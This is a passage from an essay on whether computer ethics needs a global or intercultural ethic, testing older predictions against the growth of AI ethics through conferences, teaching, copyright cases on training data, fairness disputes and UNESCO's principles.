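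Charles Ess, a media scholar at the University of Oslo, came to suspect in the 1990s that communication technology carries the cultural values of the people who design it. To gather evidence, he and Fay Sudweeks began a series of conferences on culture and technology in 1998. *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* (Ess, 2020) describes a report from the first conference about three Aboriginal peoples in Australia. Western designers assumed that a communication system should give everyone equal access to information, but these peoples restricted who could hold certain knowledge and had rules against speaking the names of the dead. Ess calls the spread of such assumptions through technology "computer-mediated colonization".

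Ess's alternative takes its name from Aristotle's phrase *pros hen*, "toward one". We call an apple healthy because it helps produce health, and an appetite healthy because it is a sign of health. The meanings differ, but both refer to health. Ess thinks moral practices can be related in the same way. Germany and the United States protect privacy mainly as an individual right, while China and Thailand protect it mainly as a good of the family or group. He interprets these as different applications of one norm.

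The approach has had some practical success. The Association of Internet Researchers began work on ethical guidelines in 2000, with a committee of 20 that included members from Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, and approved them two years later. One question was when researchers may record what people do in public. Norway was considerably stricter than the United States, but in both countries the justification depended on what the people being recorded could expect. The example is modest, drawn from a small profession and two Western countries, but the researchers reached common guidelines without first agreeing on a theory.

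Critics doubt that the method can settle harder cases. The Confucian ethicist Pak-Hang Wong objected that it tolerates too much and cannot resolve conflicts. Ess replies that people can learn from their mistakes of judgment, but he concedes that they must sometimes take a stand, and that pluralism is only one tool among several. His privacy example shows why the concession matters. Calling both individual and family norms "privacy" does not settle whether a father may read his daughter's messages, because individual privacy protects her from him but family privacy may not. According to Capurro, many Chinese people still believe there is no right to privacy within the family, although a survey suggested that young people want one.

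Capurro, who organized some of the first work on intercultural information ethics, looks for the origins of norms rather than their convergence. He thinks morality arises from experiences that all people share, such as knowing they will die, and that each culture interprets these in its own way. He sees the philosopher's task as translating between these interpretations, and he does not expect it to end. He warns that talk of a single world culture mostly reflects the interests of a small part of humanity. But one of his examples gives Górniak-Kocikowska some support. The Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, used to mean a shameful secret but now covers any personal information someone wants to keep from others. Contact with the rest of the world can apparently change a moral concept, even if, as the Chinese scholar Lü Yao-Huai expects, China does not become fully Westernized.

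*Information Ethics in a Different Voice* questions whether cultural differences call for a new field, and describes the supposed need for an intercultural information ethics as a dogma of the information ethics community.

### Górniak-Kocikowska's later papers

By 2001 Górniak-Kocikowska was less hopeful about how a global ethic would come about. *The Global Culture of Digital Technology and Its Ethics* (Górniak-Kocikowska, 2001) describes two possibilities. Traditional cultures might blend their values with those of the new digital civilization, or that civilization might destroy theirs in a "hostile takeover". She preferred the first but thought the second more likely. She expected a clash because computers came from a capitalist society that puts the individual first, while most societies follow religious traditions that put the community first. She suggested that people could at least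 reduce the harm by learning from dialogue between religions.

If one civilization's values spread across the world by destroying the rest, the original prediction of a global ethic would come true in a sense, but that ethic would involve the domination she had warned against in 1995.

Ten years after the Leicester conference, Górniak-Kocikowska wrote of her paper, "I am happy that I was not wrong then." She was referring to her claim that the computer revolution was global and that computer ethics therefore had to be global too. She did not say that the new ethic had arrived. She now wanted the field to act as a watchdog and prevent a few people from using information and communication technology to enslave everyone else.

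Górniak-Kocikowska later said a little more about what the ethic should contain. In *From computer ethics to the ethics of global ICT society* (2007), she proposed that it should focus on relations between the weak and the strong, the rich and the poor, and the healthy and the sick, and look at each problem from both sides. This is a recommendation about what to study, and it is compatible with either Kant's theory or Bentham's. In *ICT and the tension between old and new* (2008), she argued for a "grass root" theory of global society with "a universally accepted ethical foundation". This theory would build on the universal agreement that she had set out to predict in 1995.

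In another paper, on globalization and happiness, Górniak-Kocikowska considers a conflict that such a foundation would have to settle between contented people, who want their lives to stay as they are, and discontented people, who want change. A global society that runs on constant change will favor the discontented, and she asks whose happiness it should sacrifice.

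## What the growth of AI ethics shows about the two predictions

Johnson and Górniak-Kocikowska made their predictions before the ethics of artificial intelligence was an academic field. That field is now larger than the computer ethics of the 1990s, so it is a good test of both predictions. If Johnson was right, questions about AI should need neither a separate field nor a new ethical theory. If Górniak-Kocikowska was right, those questions should be pushing people toward a common ethic.

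### The field and its names

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has retired its entry on computer and information ethics, which it last archived in summer 2020. It published Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020) on April 30 of that year. The encyclopedia gives no reason for the retirement, so the timing does not show that one subject replaced the other.

AI ethics soon had its own institutions. Two annual conferences began in 2018, one on AI, ethics and society (AIES) and one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, count 1,775 papers in their proceedings up to July 9, 2025, with 833 from AIES and 942 from FAccT. The journal *AI and Ethics* reached its fifth volume in 2025. Companies have also hired specialists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that AI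 governance roles grew by 17% in 2025, while the share of businesses without any policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%.

The older institutions of computer ethics have continued to operate. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, which dates from 1999, published its 27th volume in 2025. *Computer ethics beyond mere compliance* (Volkman 2015) describes how Bynum and Rogerson handed ETHICOMP over to a new generation after twenty years. The online archive PhilArchive still has a "Computer Ethics" category, which contained 1,181 works in October 2025. One of its three recommended introductions is Müller's entry on AI, so at least some philosophers regard AI ethics as part of computer ethics.

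Johnson expected computer ethics to disappear only once people were used to the technology, so she could reply that AI is too new to test her prediction. But specialists evidently still find moral questions in familiar technology. Many of the 2025 articles in the PhilArchive category are about things people have used for years, such as dating apps, Airbnb ratings and online contact with old friends.

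The name has changed more than the field. Müller thinks "computer ethics" sounds dated because it draws attention to the machines, which made sense when they were large visible boxes. People now also speak of information ethics, digital ethics, data ethics and robot ethics. He suspects that "computing" and "digital" will eventually merge into "technology", and that people will care as little about whether a device computes as they do about what powers a car. The comparison is weaker now that drivers and governments care a great deal whether a car is electric. But *The Rise of Tech Ethics* (2024) gives some support to his guess about the name, since it uses "tech ethics" for everything from government commissions to the tools engineers use.

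In 2001 Moor predicted that people would still regard these issues as problems of computer ethics even after computers had disappeared into clothes and walls. Müller writes that the prediction has "undoubtedly held up". The prediction seems right about the field, but Müller's own account of the changing labels shows that it is only partly right about the name.

Müller expects the labels to merge. Sætra and Danaher (2022) argue in *To Each Technology Its Own Ethics* that the labels should never have multiplied. They accept that every technology raises moral questions, but think more general branches of ethics already cover most of these questions. In their view, separate fields for computers, data, robots and AI have unclear boundaries and duplicate work, and researchers in them may lose sight of basic ethical insights.

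Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some evidence for the second complaint. They compared the AIES and FAccT papers with 1,780 papers on AI safety, a neighboring field that focuses on preventing harm from increasingly capable systems. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency and weak governance. Yet when a language model scored the papers on how much they engaged with the other field, 95.4% fell into the "disengagement" category. This is what one would expect if Sætra and Danaher were right, but it does not prove that the two fields duplicate each other, because a paper on a narrow problem may have no reason to discuss the other field.

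Separate ethical frameworks have continued to multiply despite their advice. Smedley (2025) reports that UNESCO's member states adopted one for neurotechnology in November 2025, four years after adopting one for AI.

### Ethics inside computing courses

The best evidence for Johnson comes from universities, where ethics has been moving into ordinary computing courses. At Harvard, philosophers and computer scientists together write short ethics modules for technical classes, an approach known as embedded ethics. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, reports that between 2017 and 2023 the program reached every major area of computer science except the theory of computation.

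Dougherty, who teaches at West Point, wants to fill that gap. One of his examples is Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can reliably check every other program for a given kind of behavior. After proving it, a class could look for companies whose advertised guarantees would require such a program. Such a discussion takes about fifteen minutes and needs no separate course.

The change is far from complete. Dougherty cites a survey of 100 American degree programs in which 55% required some teaching of ethics, either in a separate course or within other courses, and 45% required none. Another survey found that 33% of 250 programs required a separate course. The samples differ, so the figures do not show how much of the teaching takes place within other courses.

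Embedded teaching may also need constant reinforcement. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) reports research in which students rated their own ability lower by the following semester, until another module raised the ratings again. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) reports the criticism that the approach provides no overall ethical framework for decisions that span several contexts.

Embedded ethics only partly fulfills Johnson's prediction, even where it works well. It has made ethics part of learning to program, which is different from making it part of everyday morality, and Harvard still needs philosophers to help write the modules. This is closer to Marturano's forecast that questions about computers would pass to specialists in other fields.

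In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2024) calls for AI ethics to move further in that direction. Mussgnug complains that AI ethicists often treat AI as a separate area of ethics and invent principles for it, when the people who use it already have rules. For example, some companies that offer mental health chatbots have shared data from users' most personal conversations for targeted advertising. A therapist who did this would break a long-established duty of confidentiality. Mussgnug thinks the same duty should apply to the chatbot from the start, without anyone translating it into a principle for AI. That Mussgnug has to argue for this suggests it is not yet normal practice.

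### Copyrighted books as training data

The use of copyrighted books to train AI models is a good test of Johnson's claim that inherited ethical theory is enough, and a harder one than a chatbot that betrays confidences. To train a language model, a company copies a huge number of texts, without the consent of many of the writers, and adjusts the model's numerical settings until it predicts the texts well.

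In Johnson's terms, the problem clearly belongs to the old genus of property, but the purpose of the copying is new. People who copied a program in the 1980s wanted to use that program. An AI company copies a novel to train a model, not for the story, and the model may then write things that compete with the novel.

American courts have had to decide whether training is fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use. He compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write, which may also lead to more competing books. But he ruled that fair use did not excuse Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

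Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge on the same court, Vince Chhabria, rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He reasoned that a model, unlike a child, can use books to produce an endless stream of competing works. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had not offered enough evidence that its models would harm the market for their books.

European courts have had to decide whether a trained model is, or contains, a copy of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image generator was not a copy of the photographs it was trained on, because it did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorized. The facts and the laws differed, but both courts faced much the same puzzle that Moor found in the ownership of programs.

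The case closely fits Johnson's description of a new species. Both American judges started from the same law, and much of their disagreement was about which comparison to use. Johnson thought people often make the moral decision when they choose the comparison. The rulings are weak evidence about ethical theory, though, because judges have to apply existing law whether or not moral philosophy is adequate.

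The theories seem to apply. A follower of Bentham would weigh the benefits of the models against the writers' lost income and the books that nobody will write as a result. A follower of Kant would ask whether a company could will that everyone take other people's work without permission. Both have a method, though they may reach different answers, and the follower of Bentham needs economic facts that nobody has yet.

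### The case for a new moral theory

Johnson has since written about AI herself. In *Ethical AI Is Not about AI*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2023) question whether adding ethics to AI can produce ethical AI. Adding them makes sense only if they are the same kind of thing, which raises the question of whether a machine can compute ethics. Johnson and Verdicchio suggest that social conventions and practices could connect ethics and AI.

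A dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, illustrates the difficulty. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes how the company behind the program and the news organization ProPublica used different statistical measures of fairness. The company checked whether a given score meant the same risk for Black and white defendants, and found no discrimination. ProPublica checked whether Black and white defendants who did not reoffend were equally likely to get a high-risk score, and found that Black defendants were more likely to get one. A programmer can build either measure into a system, but someone first has to decide which kind of fairness matters, which is an old kind of moral question.

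Ratti also doubts that AI has produced any new moral principles. The only real candidate is explainability, the demand that people be able to find out why a system reached its decision. Ratti thinks it reduces to a combination of older principles, such as justice and respect for autonomy.

Other philosophers think AI has created a "responsibility gap". If an AI system causes harm, it may be wrong to blame the system, which is not conscious, and also wrong to blame its developer or user, who did not control what it did. Theories that assume there is always someone to hold responsible would not cover such cases. But Demirtas (2025), in *AI responsibility gap: not new, inevitable, unproblematic*, denies that such gaps are new, and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones. Johnson expected this sort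 of conceptual revision, which does not amount to a new theory.

The possibility that AI systems will one day have interests of their own is a bigger challenge. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), point out that people could copy such a mind like any other software. If every copy had a vote, anyone with enough computers could win an election. A digital mind might also get far more happiness out of the same resources than a human does, in which case Bentham's theory seems to imply that we should give it nearly everything.

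This is probably the best argument that AI requires new moral theory, but it is not decisive. Bentham's theory does give an answer, though one most people would reject. Philosophers have also known of the problem since at least 1974, when Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's losses that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone to it. AI might turn his thought experiment into a practical problem, and people might then abandon or repair a theory they had tolerated. The argument depends on whether an AI system can have experiences, which nobody has established.

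Mussgnug, who generally opposes treating AI as a new moral domain, concedes that an autonomous general intelligence might require us to fundamentally rethink our norms. Mussgnug sets the question aside because most AI work concerns systems built for a single task. That reason is weaker now than it was a few years ago, because general-purpose models do many kinds of work.

In 2001 Moor predicted something in between, that work in computer ethics would leave ethical theory "recognizable but reconfigured", and Müller thinks he was right. Müller's example of what philosophy could learn from is the question of when an artificial agent is truly responsible for its actions. Philosophers used to discuss responsibility almost entirely with human beings in mind. So far, though, they have revised particular concepts more than they have changed ethical theories.

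### Shared principles and common practice

By the late 2010s, governments, companies and professional bodies were publishing ethical guidelines for AI. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of these documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and found considerable agreement on five principles: transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But no principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed on what the principles meant and how to put them into practice. Most came from richer countries, and Africa and South America were barely represented. According to Mussgnug, publication of such guidelines peaked around 2018, and many ethicists have since lost faith in high-level principles.

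The agreement extended to governments in November 2021, when all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). UNESCO's head at the time, Audrey Azoulay, called it the first global framework of its kind and said that states would be responsible for applying it and would report on their progress (Global Issues, *193 countries adopt the first global agreement*, 2021). The United States, which was not a member at the time, rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

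The principles of AI ethics have drawn wide agreement. Stanford HAI's report lists the documents that support each principle of responsible AI, and it cites UNESCO, the European Union, the OECD and the American standards agency NIST for privacy, fairness, transparency and explainability. Critics of a global ethic might have expected less agreement. But the report also notes that improving a system's privacy can make it less fair, and that no framework exists for deciding between the two. Governments that accept every principle can therefore still disagree about what to do when principles conflict.

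Adopting the UNESCO text does not ensure that a state follows it. The text says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Within days of its adoption, IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the states that had adopted it were known to use AI for such surveillance. They broke no binding rule, because the recommendation is voluntary, and an entry that the OECD (2026) updated in May still describes it that way. Because commitments alone do not show what governments do, the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) collects evidence of implementation as well as policy commitments.

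Researchers know much less about how companies behave outside the West. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers. About 80% of them included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

States also disagree about who should oversee AI. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted to set up a 40-member scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI (AP, 2026). The United States, which has many of the leading AI companies, objected strongly, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against the panel. In November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking governments to put basic safeguards in place, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

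Even supporters of common principles leave room for difference. At UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Riyadh in September 2026, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and a research center issued a joint declaration. allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026) describes it as a call for closer international cooperation. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that the head of the Saudi data and AI authority said at the opening that countries should start from common principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures. This resembles the pluralism that Ess recommends, and it has the same weakness, because a government that wants to watch its citizens can describe surveillance as a national priority.

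The agreement also rests on older ideas rather than a new theory. The UNESCO recommendation appeals to human rights, an idea that goes back to the Enlightenment thinkers Górniak-Kocikowska considered too European. Many other guidelines borrow from medical ethics, whose best-known principles are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Ratti thinks this borrowing is legitimate because those principles are supposed to come from a morality that all people share. If so, governments could agree on them in 2021 because most people had accepted them long before computers existed.
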